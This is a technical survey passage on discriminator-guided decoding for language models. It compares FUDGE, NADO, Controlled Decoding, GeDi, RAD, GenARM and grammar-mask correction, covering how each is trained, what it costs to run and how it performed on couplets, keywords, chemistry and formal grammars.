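When all the success probabilities are small, this is close to $kR$, and the factor $k$ cancels. When some are large, the ratios between the estimates move closer to 1. In the binary-digit example with $k=15$, the estimate after a first 0 is 1/2 instead of 1/16, while the estimate after a first 1 is still 1. The guided model then starts with 0 1/3 of the time, instead of the correct 1/17.

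Importance sampling avoids this distortion. Meng and colleagues use a partly trained discriminator to guide the base model, then train the discriminator on the guided outputs, which pass more often. They weight each output's loss by $p(y)/\hat q(y)$, its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the guided model, so the expected loss is the same as with outputs sampled from the base model. Suppose the base model passes 1% of the time and the guided model 50%, with the probability of every passing output raised by the same factor. Then 1,000 guided outputs contain about 500 passes with a weight of 0.02 each and 500 failures with a weight of 1.98 each. The weighted pass rate is still 1%, but the discriminator learns from 500 passing outputs instead of 10. The method becomes unstable if the guided model makes some outputs far too rare, because any that do appear get very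 large weights.

Importance sampling needs a discriminator that already works a little. Meng and colleagues get one from a warm-up phase, which adjusts only the discriminator so that the guided model assigns a higher probability to texts known to pass. In their keyword experiments, they always used the warm-up when the base model hadn't seen the keywords, because training did not work in practice without it. When the base model had seen the keywords, the warm-up made the results slightly worse.

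The temperature settings in the table address a different problem, the lack of variety among samples. Marian assigns such high probability to one translation that the eight samples for a sentence were usually identical. A temperature above 1 produces more varied samples, and a weight again corrects for the change. A temperature of 5/4 improved the score by 0.2 BLEU points and 5/3 gave no improvement, so the effect is small if it is real.

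Yang and Klein's couplets were an even harder case, because their 10 million training texts contained essentially no correct ones. They trained separate discriminators for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, each of which has plenty of positive examples, and multiplied the three estimates. Multiplying them is correct only if the three properties are independent given the prefix.

### Learning from the base model's token probabilities

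The recipe so far uses the base model only as a source of samples. But the base model also provides the exact probability of each next token. Meng and colleagues use these probabilities to penalise the discriminator when its estimate for a prefix differs from the weighted average of its estimates one token later, since the true success probabilities never do. With $\hat R$ for the discriminator's estimate, the penalty is

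$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sum_{y_t}p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\hat R(y_{\le t})\;\Big\|\;\hat R(y_{<t})\Big)$$

where each of the two numbers stands for a yes-or-no distribution with that chance of yes. They add this term to the cross-entropy with a weight of 0.1 for translation and 1 for keywords.

The penalty is meant to make the discriminator's estimates for neighbouring prefixes consistent with each other. Meng and colleagues prove that when the estimates are exactly consistent, the bound on the guided distribution's error no longer grows with the length of the text. The penalty can't replace the labels, because a discriminator that gave 1/2 to every prefix would satisfy it perfectly. In a keyword experiment, the penalty also kept text quality from falling over more epochs of training, although the guided model met the keyword constraints about as well without it.

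Controlled Decoding takes the idea further. One of the two training methods that Mudgal and colleagues describe, CD-Q, uses the checker's answer or the reward only for complete outputs. For every other prefix, the training target is the weighted average of the discriminator's own current estimates one token later:

$$v(y_{<t})=\sum_{z}p(z\mid y_{<t})\,V(y_{<t},z)$$

This is called a Bellman target, after the Bellman equation in reinforcement learning, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The target is held fixed during each update, so training moves the estimate towards the target, not the reverse.

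The discriminator learns to score complete strings first, then shorter and shorter prefixes. For the binary strings, it first learns that 00000 scores 1 and 00001 scores 0. The target for 0000 is then 1/2, which makes the target for 000 equal to 1/4, and so on back to 1/16 for a single 0. The recipe with inherited labels also arrives at 1/16, but it relies on sampling the one string in sixteen, among those starting with 0, that passes.

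Because the average uses the base model's probabilities, the training texts can come from somewhere else. This is an advantage over inherited labels, which on outside text would teach the discriminator how other writers finish. However, the base model has to run during training to supply the probabilities for each target. The targets also depend on estimates that may be wrong, so an error at one prefix can spread to earlier ones. Mudgal and colleagues cite a proof of convergence for a modified version of the procedure, not for the simple one they use.

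A follow-up by Rashid, Wu and others, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), replaces the average with a maximum. The score of a prefix should equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, and therefore the score of the best answer it could still become. Training alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers and this constraint on prefixes of preferred answers. This suits someone who wants the single highest-scoring answer. With a yes-or-no checker, however, a prefix scores 1 if any ending passes, no matter how unlikely that ending is. Multiplying by this score is the same as masking, so 00000 would again appear half the time.

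### An accurate classifier can still guide badly

Cross-entropy is an average over all prefixes, but whether guidance works can depend on the ratio between two small numbers at a few of them. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (Laabid and Garg, 2026) studies this problem in chemistry. The base model takes a molecule that a chemist wants to make and outputs the molecules to make it from, written as a string of characters. The discriminator steers it towards a particular type of reaction.

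Suppose the base model prefers token $a$, and the wanted type of reaction needs token $b$. Guidance puts $b$ ahead only if

$$\log\frac{\hat R_b}{\hat R_a}>\frac1\lambda\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

where $\lambda$ multiplies the discriminator's log-probabilities and 1 is the ordinary Bayesian strength. The discriminator has to favour $b$ by a larger factor than the base model favours $a$.

Laabid and Garg use a small example with a single prefix. Only 5% of the reactions that start with this prefix are of the wanted type. Of these, 95% continue with $b$, while 95% of the others continue with $a$. The base model therefore picks $a$ about 90% of the time, and the probability of getting the wanted type is 0.28% after $a$ and 50% after $b$. With these exact values, the guided model picks $b$ 95% of the time. If the discriminator instead estimates 10% after $a$, it is no less accurate as a classifier,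 because it still predicts that the reaction will not be of the wanted type, which is nearly always correct. But the guided model's probability of picking $b$ falls to 34%, so always choosing the most likely token would produce $a$.

To estimate the small number well, the discriminator needs examples of the wanted type that continue with $a$, which make up one in 400 samples in this example. Laabid and Garg argue that it needs at least 10 of them at each prefix, or about 30 by a stricter estimate in their appendix, and that reaction data almost never contain so many. Their simulation suggests that this is too pessimistic. With 78 samples at the prefix, which would include only 0.2 such examples on average, the estimated ratio was large enough in 98.5% of 4,000 trials. This is expected, because a discriminator trained without examples of $a$ leading to the wanted type will estimate close to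 zero for $a$, which helps $b$. Their argument is more convincing for prefixes at which the wanted type never occurs in the data. Such prefixes are common, because the datasets typically list a single reaction type for each product.

Their fix, Sequence Completion Ranking, changes the training in two ways. It adds artificial failures by replacing the last token of a prefix with a random one and giving the result a label of its own, "wrong token". It also adds a ranking loss, computed from the guided score $s$, which is the sum of the base model's and the discriminator's log-probabilities for a token:

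$$\max\big(0,\;\gamma+s(\hat a)-s(b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the correct next token in a training example, $\hat a$ is the token to which the base model assigns the highest probability among the others, and $\gamma$ is a margin, set to 1. The loss is zero once guidance makes $b$ at least $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as $\hat a$.

With this extra term, the success probability no longer minimises the loss. The discriminator instead learns to boost certain tokens by whatever factor is needed to outweigh the base model's probabilities. This would distort sampling from the conditioned distribution, but Laabid and Garg use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes at each step, so they only need the right token to stay among the candidates. They prove that strong enough guidance will bring in an output with the wanted property if the discriminator scores the prefixes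 of such an output above some threshold and the prefixes of failed outputs that diverge from it below a lower threshold. Whether a trained discriminator meets this condition has to be tested, and they measured the upper threshold only on strings that were at least 95% complete.

The main test was to plan complete syntheses for 190 molecules, with at most 100 calls to the base model for each. Without guidance, the search found a route for 16.8% of them. Guidance by reaction type raised this to 78.4%, and guidance towards a given starting material raised it to 95.3%. For 33 molecules, only guided searches found a route.

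Not all of these large gains are due to the new loss. The guided searches took the reaction type or starting material at each step from a known route, to imitate a chemist who has a plan, while the unguided search had no such hint. When Laabid and Garg gave the search algorithm the same hint about reaction types without changing the token probabilities, it solved 76%. They report that the full method beat versions without the ranking loss or the artificial failures, but they give no solve rate for a discriminator trained with cross-entropy alone. The jump from 16.8% to 78.4% therefore reflects both the guidance and the hint, and how much the margin contributed is unknown.

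Some of the extra routes may also be chemically unsound. A second model predicted what each proposed set of ingredients would produce, and a step passed if the prediction matched the intended molecule. In tests on single steps, raising the guidance strength from 0 to 3 increased the share of outputs with the wanted reaction type from 30.2% to 37.9%, but the share that passed this check fell from 28.3% to 21.9%. The trade-off was sharper with a base model trained on data from the same benchmark. Guiding that model by reaction type raised the solve rate from 81% to 91%, but the average pass rate fell from 26% to 5%.

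## What do token-level probabilities contribute, and what do they cost?

In a guided distribution, the base model's probabilities keep the text fluent, and the discriminator's estimates steer it toward the desired property. The base model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway, so most of the extra computation goes into the discriminator's estimates.

### What goes wrong without either one

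Suppose the base model has written "The potato is a", the checker passes texts that are negative about potatoes, and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Base probability | Success estimate | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | 90% | 2% | 0.0180 | 37% |
| pretty | 9.9% | 30% | 0.0297 | 61% |
| awful | 0.1% | 95% | 0.0010 | 2% |

"Awful" has the best chance of leading to a pass, but it needs "an" before it, so the base model almost never writes it here.

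The base model alone writes "root" 90% of the time, and about 5% of its texts pass. If we instead drew tokens in proportion to the discriminator's success estimates alone, we would get "The potato is a awful" three times out of four. Guidance combines the two, which makes "pretty" the most likely token. Guiding only this token would raise the pass rate to 21%.

Dropping the base model is much worse with a full vocabulary. Most tokens don't affect sentiment, so each has about the same success estimate as the prefix, here 5%. Together, fifty thousand such tokens outweigh "awful" by more than 2,000 to 1, so the output would be a string of random tokens.

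Yang and Klein found a related failure in a baseline that added a fixed bonus to the logit of every word on a topic list. The number of different two-word sequences, divided by the number of words, was 0.78 with a bonus of 1 and 0.74 with a bonus of 4, but it fell to 0.09 with a bonus of 8 because the model kept repeating the listed words. A bonus of 8 multiplies a word's odds by about 3,000, which is enough to override the base model's predictions. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, fell from 35 to 15. Low perplexity usually counts as a sign of fluency, but repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is easy to predict.

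The same tension is milder when the guidance is weaker. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) used a discriminator based on GPT-2 Small to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. Their method, RAD, considers only the base model's k most likely tokens and multiplies the probability of each by $e^{\beta\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the discriminator's score between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. For unguided GPT-2 Large, this worst-case toxicity averaged 0.384, and perplexity was 11.3.

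| Strength $\beta$ | Toxicity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 12.5 | 0.267 | 16.9 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 13.7 | 0.146 | 19.0 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 20.0 | 0.099 | 32.8 |

Going from 20 candidate tokens to 50 hardly changed toxicity but made the text noticeably less fluent. Besides supplying the weights in the product, the base model therefore provides a ranking that keeps out unlikely tokens a strong discriminator might otherwise promote.

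### Running the discriminator on every candidate

The simplest discriminator takes one prefix and returns one number, so comparing candidate tokens requires appending each one to the text and running the discriminator on each result. Scoring a whole vocabulary this way would take tens of thousands of passes per generated token, so FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely tokens, and RAD scores 20 or 50. A token outside the list can't be chosen, however much it would help. Yang and Klein give this as one reason FUDGE cannot guarantee that an output has the desired property.

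Each pass can take less computation if the discriminator is a transformer in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Adding a token then doesn't change the activations for earlier tokens, so a program can store them and process only the new token. For a text of 100 tokens with 20 candidates at each step, this reduces the number of tokens the discriminator processes from about 100,000 to 2,000.

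The remaining computation depends on the number of candidates and the relative size of the two models. Deng and Raffel estimate that scoring 20 candidates with GPT-2 Small takes 3.4 billion operations per token. GPT-2 Large needs only 1.4 billion to generate a token, so guidance raises the total computation to 3.4 times as much. LLaMA 65B, a Meta model from 2023, needs 129 billion, so the same discriminator would add only 3%. These estimates count operations, not running time, and Deng and Raffel note that storing activations for every candidate takes up memory, which slows generation.

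Discriminators have grown since then. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses one with 1.23 billion parameters to judge whether a source document supports the text generated so far. By the same kind of estimate, scoring seven candidates would take more computation than running a base model with 8 billion parameters.

*Length Value Model* (2026), which steers output length, reports that scoring the top candidates at every step made generation 4.55 times slower, even with stored activations and all candidates in one batch. Scoring only the 19.5% of steps where the base model's next-token distribution had an entropy of at least 0.5 cut the slowdown to 1.90 times. At lower entropy, the base model puts nearly all the probability on one token, so guidance usually has little to change.

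The exceptions could matter, though. In the chemistry example from the previous section, the base model chose the wrong token about 90% of the time, while exact guidance chose the right one 95% of the time. The entropy at that step is about 0.3, so this rule would have skipped it. Skipping is probably safer for length, which depends on many small choices, than for a property that a single token can determine.

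### Scoring the whole vocabulary at once

A discriminator can also score every possible next token in a single pass, just as a language model returns a logit for each. In NADO, the discriminator reads the prefix once and outputs a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, where entry $v$ estimates the probability of success after adding $v$. The two models can run in parallel. Since the discriminator is usually much smaller, Meng and colleagues say the total time is at most twice the base model's.

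Meng and colleagues and Mudgal and colleagues both describe using one discriminator pass per generated token. But Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024), in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, class the discriminator in Mudgal and colleagues' method, Controlled Decoding, among those that need a pass per candidate. They also say, however, that its loss was designed for one-pass scorers.

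The single pass makes training harder. A training text contains only one next token after each prefix, so its label applies to one entry of the vector, and the tens of thousands of other entries have no direct target. The consistency penalty in NADO helps a little because it includes a weighted sum over all the entries.

### Comparing two language models

GeDi gets its scores from a language model that Krause and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled texts, each with a code for its class at the front. During generation they run this model twice on the same prefix, once with the code for the wanted class $c$ and once with the code for the opposite class $\bar c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class:

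$$\hat P(c\mid y_{\le t})=\frac{P(c)\prod_{j\le t}P(y_j\mid y_{<j},c)}{\sum_{c'\in\{c,\bar c\}}P(c')\prod_{j\le t}P(y_j\mid y_{<j},c')}$$

Both runs produce probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the factors for earlier tokens were already computed at earlier steps, so two passes are enough to score every candidate. The guided probability of a token $v$ is proportional to $p(v\mid y_{<t})\,\hat P(c\mid y_{<t},v)^{\omega}$, where $\omega>1$ strengthens the guidance.

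Suppose the prefix is equally likely under both codes, and the classes are equally common. If "pretty" has a probability of 8% under the code for negative reviews and 2% under the code for positive ones, its score for negative sentiment is 80%. If "cinematic" has a probability of 3% under both, the score stays at 50%.

This cancellation matters because the discriminator was trained on film reviews. When Krause and colleagues had the fine-tuned model continue passages from books, human raters thought that 55% to 65% of its texts resembled film reviews. When the same model guided GPT2-XL, they thought that 2% to 16% of the texts did. Guided generation took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for GPT2-XL alone and 3.1 for PPLM.

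Even if the fine-tuned model fits its data perfectly, the formula estimates how the labelled texts end rather than how the base model would finish them. It is also less exact in practice. Krause and colleagues raise each sequence probability to the power $\alpha/t$, where $\alpha$ is a learned constant, because this works better for texts of varying length. The exponent also makes each token move the estimate less as the text grows, which a larger $\omega$ can partly offset. They also remove some low-scoring tokens, and describe these rules as heuristics.

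### A reward made of token log-probabilities

A reward model trained on complete answers can divide its score among the tokens in any way at all, as the previous section explained. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *GenARM*, remove this freedom by requiring the reward to be the log-probability of the answer under a second language model, $\pi_r$:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

They train $\pi_r$ on pairs of answers with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. At every step its probabilities must sum to 1, which fixes how the reward is divided among the tokens. The guided distribution is

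$$\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;p(v\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(v\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

which takes one pass through each model. Here a smaller $\beta$ means stronger guidance.

Xu and colleagues prove that the restriction on the reward doesn't reduce its expressive power. Any reward becomes a log-probability once we subtract a constant that depends only on the prompt, and this changes neither which answers are preferred nor the best whole-output distribution. However, sampling one token at a time can still be inexact. Suppose the base model opens an answer with A or B equally often, and each opening has one good and one bad ending. The base model finds the good ending 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Conditioning on a good answer should produce A 10% of the time. But $\pi_r$ reflects only the rewards, which are the same for both openings, so it gives A and B 50% each. The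 guided model then opens with A half the time, which is the same error that masking makes.

GenARM still did well in tests. On 300 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, it won 65% of comparisons with ARGS, which scores prefixes with an ordinary reward model, and lost 26%. It won 48% and lost 45% against the same base model fine-tuned with DPO, a standard way of training on preference pairs. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens with two models of 7 billion parameters each. Transfer-Q, which writes a 20-token continuation for each of ten candidates before choosing one, took 131 seconds.

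The table sets out what each method multiplies the base probability by, before rescaling.

| Method | Factor for token $v$ | Discriminator passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | $\hat R(y_{<t},v)$ | 200 |
| RAD | $e^{\beta\rho(y_{<t},v)}$ | 20 or 50 |
| NADO | $\hat R(y_{<t},v)$ | 1 |
| Controlled Decoding, tokenwise | $e^{\lambda V(y_{<t},v)}$ | 1, as its developers describe it |
| GeDi | $\hat P(c\mid y_{<t},v)^{\omega}$ | 2 |
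| GenARM | $\pi_r(v\mid y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$ | 1 |

### What a single pass might miss

The one-pass scorer that Troshin and colleagues study summarises the prefix as a vector of $d$ numbers, and scores each token by the inner product of that vector and the token's own vector. In a table of these scores with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, each row is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, so the table has a rank of at most $d$. For GPT-2 Small, $d$ is 768, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. A discriminator that takes each candidate token as input has no such limit, because the prefix and the candidate interact in all its layers.

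Troshin and colleagues give an example of this limit. In a list of people, a text scores 1 if a first name is followed by the right surname and 0 if it is followed by certain wrong ones. With $n$ people the table has rank $n$, even if nearly half of its entries are unknown, so a one-pass scorer cannot reproduce it once $n$ exceeds $d$. The limit applies only to exact scores. Spacing the pairs around a circle gives each first name's correct surname the *highest* score with only two dimensions, although the margins become tiny when there are many names.

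The limit did not matter for toxicity and sentiment, because the full tables of scores from RAD's discriminators had ranks below $d$. A table of low rank could also closely fit the training data, but this is weaker evidence. Most long prefixes appear only once in the data, and a table with one known entry per row can be completed with rank 1, whatever the true scores are.

Troshin and colleagues tested this more directly by building a one-pass version, RAD-Q. They trained it to copy the original discriminator's scores, and added a penalty that pulled the scores of random tokens towards a common baseline for the prefix. If all candidates get the baseline score, guidance leaves the base model's distribution unchanged. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, RAD-Q matched the original's trade-off between toxicity and fluency, and did slightly better on sentiment. Training RAD-Q directly on the labelled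 texts gave slightly worse results. Troshin and colleagues suspect that copying helps because the original discriminator gives each context one consistent score, whereas the raw labels conflict.

One pass can therefore replace 20 with little loss for these two properties. Both depend heavily on individual words, and a table that gives each token the same score in every context has rank 1. Properties that depend on particular combinations of words could be harder. Troshin and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Han and colleagues in which scoring each candidate separately worked better.

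### Is tokenwise control needed?

Blockwise guidance uses the discriminator to score multi-token continuations instead of single tokens. It samples K continuations of M tokens each from the base model's unchanged probabilities and keeps the one with the best score.

Mudgal and colleagues compared tokenwise and blockwise guidance using PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the base model and the starting point for the discriminator. When the goal was longer answers, tokenwise guidance achieved a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than fine-tuning with DPO and similar methods. Blockwise guidance did better still, and with K = 6 it matched the length and divergence of best-of-K with K = 50.

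The approaches differed more clearly in the experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, where a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged whether guided answers were better than unguided ones. Tokenwise guidance gained little over the fine-tuned baselines. Blockwise guidance gained much more but did not match best-of-K, either here or when the goal was better summaries.

The quality of the discriminator probably explains much of this. On pairs of complete answers, the discriminators picked the one that people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they learned from and 50% for guessing. Two tokens usually differ only slightly in how they affect an answer's helpfulness, so errors of this size can easily hide the difference, while two 32-token passages can differ much more. Longer blocks don't help every discriminator, though. In the length experiment, one trained with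 inherited labels worked well token by token but poorly on blocks, and its predictions were much noisier than those of CD-Q, the version trained with Bellman targets.

Mudgal and colleagues also varied the block size and found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. They didn't try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the savings over best-of-K would disappear. The finding comes with a problem of measurement. For an answer of $L$ tokens, they did not measure the divergence of blockwise guidance but used an upper bound,

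$$\Big(\log K-\frac{K-1}{K}\Big)\Big\lceil\frac{L}{M}\Big\rceil$$

With K = 6 and an answer of 128 tokens, the bound on the divergence is 3.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 15.3 for blocks of 8. The bound assumes that every choice between blocks changes the distribution as much as possible, but short samples are often identical. If the base model gives one token a probability of 99%, six draws of that single position all produce that token 94% of the time. Choosing among the six draws then adds at most 0.06 to the divergence, while the bound allows 0.96. Some of the apparent disadvantage of small blocks may therefore come from the looseness of the bound.

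The comparisons in *GenARM* also suggest that a better token-level discriminator changes the result. ARGS guides single tokens and CARDS chooses between short segments, both using reward models trained on complete answers. Counting a tie as half a win, ARGS scored 27% against the DPO model and CARDS scored 42%, so longer units helped when the discriminator had not learned to judge prefixes. GenARM, which uses a reward model built to score tokens, scored 51%. In a direct comparison, it beat CARDS 55% to 40% and ran 12 times faster. Xu and colleagues changed the discriminator and the method together, so this doesn't show that guiding single tokens is better in itself.

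Tokenwise guidance has a clear advantage when a pass depends on a token that the base model seldom writes. In the chemistry example, the right token has a base probability of 9.5%. Exact tokenwise guidance produces it 95% of the time, while six sampled blocks include it at least once only 45% of the time. Matching the 95% would take 30 sampled blocks.

Token-level guidance also takes less compute than blockwise guidance when the base model is large. Blockwise guidance with K = 6 has the base model write six tokens for every one it keeps. This takes much less compute than best-of-50, but adds far more than the 3% that RAD would add to the compute of running LLaMA 65B.

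### What access each method needs

Someone who runs the base model on their own computers can use any of these methods. Through a provider's API, the choice depends on what the provider exposes. PPLM needs gradients, which OpenAI's API for GPT-3 did not offer in 2021, as Yang and Klein point out. FUDGE and GeDi need only next-token probabilities, and Krause and colleagues released code that guides GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

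Troshin and colleagues assume that a provider returns at least the logits for a small number of the most likely tokens, and acknowledge that some interfaces are more restrictive. A short list limits guidance just as scoring only a few candidates does. If the provider returns five tokens and the one that would lead to a pass ranks sixth, the discriminator cannot promote it. If tokens are chosen outside the provider's system, each token also needs its own request, so a 500-token answer takes 500 requests in sequence.

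Blockwise guidance needs only samples, as long as the provider lets users limit the length of each sample and continue from text they choose. With blocks of 32 tokens, the same answer takes 16 rounds of K samples. Best-of-K needs neither feature, since it works with complete answers.

Training a discriminator can require more access to the base model than using it for guidance does. Both NADO's consistency penalty and the Bellman targets in Controlled Decoding use the base model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Training on inherited labels needs only sampled outputs and the checker's results, so a discriminator trained this way and used blockwise can guide a model whose probabilities are hidden.

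## How well does the guidance work on properties that can be checked?

When a rule decides whether an output passes, researchers can measure the pass rate without human judgment. They also need separate measurements of text quality and closeness to the correct conditional distribution. A model that always repeats one fluent, valid sentence has a perfect pass rate and high quality, but its outputs are far from that distribution.

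In 2021 and 2022, Yang and Klein and Meng and colleagues measured pass rate and quality, using versions of GPT-2 as base models. In 2026, Özgü and colleagues measured closeness, and Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, returned to pass rate and quality. (This Kim is not the Kim of the 3SAT proof.)

| Study | Pass rate | Text quality | Closeness |
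|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Klein | Lines that pass | Grammaticality, perplexity | No |
| Meng and colleagues | Keywords used | BLEU, human ratings | No |
| Özgü and colleagues | No | No | KL divergence |
| Kim and colleagues | Outputs that pass | Tasks solved, facts kept | No |

### Couplets

In FUDGE's couplet test, GPT2-Medium received the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to write the second. The second line had to fit the metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. The checker looked up stresses and rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary and accepted only perfect rhymes. The discriminator for each of the three conditions was a small recurrent network with layers 300 units wide.

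| Method | Lines that pass | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium, unguided | 0% | 0.52 | 44 |
| PPLM | 0% | 0.54 | 61 |
| GPT2-Medium, fine-tuned | 21% | 0.44 | 56 |
| FUDGE | 44% | 0.44 | 71 |

FUDGE passed twice as often as the fine-tuned model and scored the same on grammaticality, measured as the average probability, according to a classifier, that a line is grammatical. FUDGE's perplexity was clearly higher than the unguided model's, but the difference from the fine-tuned model could be noise because perplexity varied enormously from line to line.

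Even perfect guidance would reduce quality somewhat here. The unguided model passed in none of 154 attempts, so its true pass rate is probably below 2%. It seldom writes lines that pass, and another language model will probably assign them low probability too. Separating this unavoidable loss from damage caused by bad estimates would require comparing FUDGE's lines with passing lines from the unguided model, which produced none.

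PPLM failed because its predictors of metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that the hidden layer these predictors read does not hold the information in an easily usable form. FUDGE's networks read the text itself, and their exact design mattered little, since a more uniform architecture still passed 39% of the time. Most of FUDGE's failures involved the rhyme or ending the sentence on the tenth syllable. A few lines could not pass because Shakespeare's line ended in a word missing from the dictionary, such as "prognosticate", for which the checker accepts no rhyme.

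Yang and Klein also tested topic control. They gave the discriminator one list of topic words and counted how many distinct words each text used from a held-out list of related words, so repeating the given words did not raise the score. GPT2-Medium averaged 0.22, PPLM 0.48 and FUDGE 0.59. Doubling the strength of the guidance raised FUDGE's score to 0.76, but it also raised perplexity from 41 to 57 and lowered grammaticality from 0.79 to 0.74.

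### Keywords

Each task in the CommonGen dataset is to write a sentence that uses every word in a short list, in any order and with any inflection. Given "look", "forward", "discuss" and "NeurIPS" (a machine learning conference), the guided model in Meng and colleagues' experiment wrote "We look forward to meeting and discussing the future of NeurIPS."

Both base models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 Large. One was trained to write a sentence from the keywords, and the other was trained on CommonGen sentences without the keywords. In both cases the discriminator received the keywords as input. It was a transformer with four layers, compared with 36 in GPT-2 Large. The checker passed a sentence only if it contained every keyword.

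| Base model | Guidance | Keyword coverage | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the keywords | None | 87.0% | 23.5 |
| Sees the keywords | NADO | 97.1% | 30.8 |
| Never sees them | None | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| Never sees them | Warm-up only | 79.7% | 20.9 |
| Never sees them | Warm-up and NADO | 96.1% | 26.2 |

Coverage on CommonGen is normally the share of required words that appear, which is more lenient than the checker. The 8.5% makes sense only as this kind of share, because a model that isn't given the keywords will almost never include all of them by chance.

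The base model that isn't given the keywords is therefore the harder test. Suppose there are four keywords and the model includes each one independently. The model that is given them would then pass about 57% of the time, and the discriminator would only have to prevent omissions. The other model would pass about once in 19,000 sentences. Its true rate is higher because real keywords tend to occur together, but the discriminator is still the guided model's only source of information about the task. Guidance also has to shift the distribution much further. The smallest possible KL divergence from the base model is $-\log R$, where $R$ is the base model's pass rate. On these rough figures, that is 0.6 for the model that is given the keywords and 9.9 for the one that isn't.

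Training is also harder because almost no samples pass. The warm-up phase alone raised coverage from 8.5% to 79.7%. During that phase, the discriminator is probably learning partly how to write sentences that pass, rather than how to forecast what the base model will do.

The rise in BLEU overstates the gain in quality. All the reference sentences contain the keywords, so a sentence that omits one loses points on both measures. The human ratings are better evidence. On a scale from 1 to 3, guidance raised the rating for how well-formed the sentences were from 2.39 to 2.51, while sentences written by people got 2.53. The overall rating rose from 2.37 to 2.47, compared with 2.56 for sentences written by people. These differences are small but statistically significant.

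The results were similar for two tasks that require the keywords in a fixed order and exact form. With the base model that was not given the keywords, coverage rose from 5.4% to 95.6% for seven keywords in restaurant and shop reviews, and from 0.9% to 92.3% for four keywords in news sentences. A weaker base model limited the result. Guiding the smallest GPT-2, which was given the keywords, raised its CommonGen coverage from 76.8% to 85.5%, still below that of unguided GPT-2 Large.

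NADO leaves out about 3% of the keywords. InsNet, a model that builds its sentence around the keywords, included all of them but had a BLEU-4 score of only 18.7. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) showed how to guarantee the keywords while still using the base model to choose the wording. The method expresses the constraint as a finite-state machine and blocks any token that would leave the machine unable to reach a valid end within the remaining token budget. Ordinary masks ignore the budget, so a model writing JSON can keep opening brackets, each one legal, until it runs out of tokens.

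Dang and colleagues add a hidden Markov model of the kind described earlier to account for how likely each ending is, because blocking tokens that can't lead to a valid output doesn't do this. They used the combination in a sampler that reweights many drafts in parallel to correct the remaining errors. On CommonGen, function calls and database queries, the sampler approached the conditional distribution with far fewer drafts than it needed with ordinary masking.

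### Correcting a grammar mask

SHIM, the corrector that Özgü and colleagues built, also starts from a mask. The mask ensures that any finished output fits the grammar, so SHIM only has to undo the distortion that masking causes.

SHIM's discriminator uses information that the masking tool computes anyway. To decide which tokens are legal, the tool runs a lexer, which groups characters into the words of the formal language, and a parser, which tracks how those words fit together. Suppose the base model is writing the formula "(bvand s t)" and has so far produced "(", "b" and "v". The parser has processed only the bracket, so an operator must come next. The lexer has the unfinished word "bv", which could still become "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor", depending on whether the next token is, perhaps, "a", "l" or "o". The discriminator's only inputs are the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate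 token.

To train the discriminator, Özgü and colleagues sampled 1,000 outputs per grammar from the base model without a mask. They ran each output through the parser and recorded the two states and the token at every step. Each step received the label of the complete output, as in the basic recipe. They then fitted either a logistic regression or a network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Fitting took at most five minutes.

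The base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a 2023 model with about seven billion parameters. The main test used 14 grammars for formulas about four-bit numbers. The baselines were Syncode, a masking tool, and ASAp, an online sampling method that gradually corrects its probabilities using the dead ends it reaches.

The table gives averages over the 14 grammars, calculated from the published figures. Lower divergence is better.

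| Method | KL divergence | Grammars where it beats masking | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | | 2.97 |
| Online sampling | 0.351 | 3 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small network | 0.035 | 11 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |

The logistic regression brought the output more than four times closer to the target than masking did, and it was slightly faster. Özgü and colleagues think this is because it avoids the long detours that masking can force the base model to take. The version that sees only the candidate token gives each token the same correction everywhere. It was three to four times worse than the full versions, so most of the benefit comes from the parser and lexer states.

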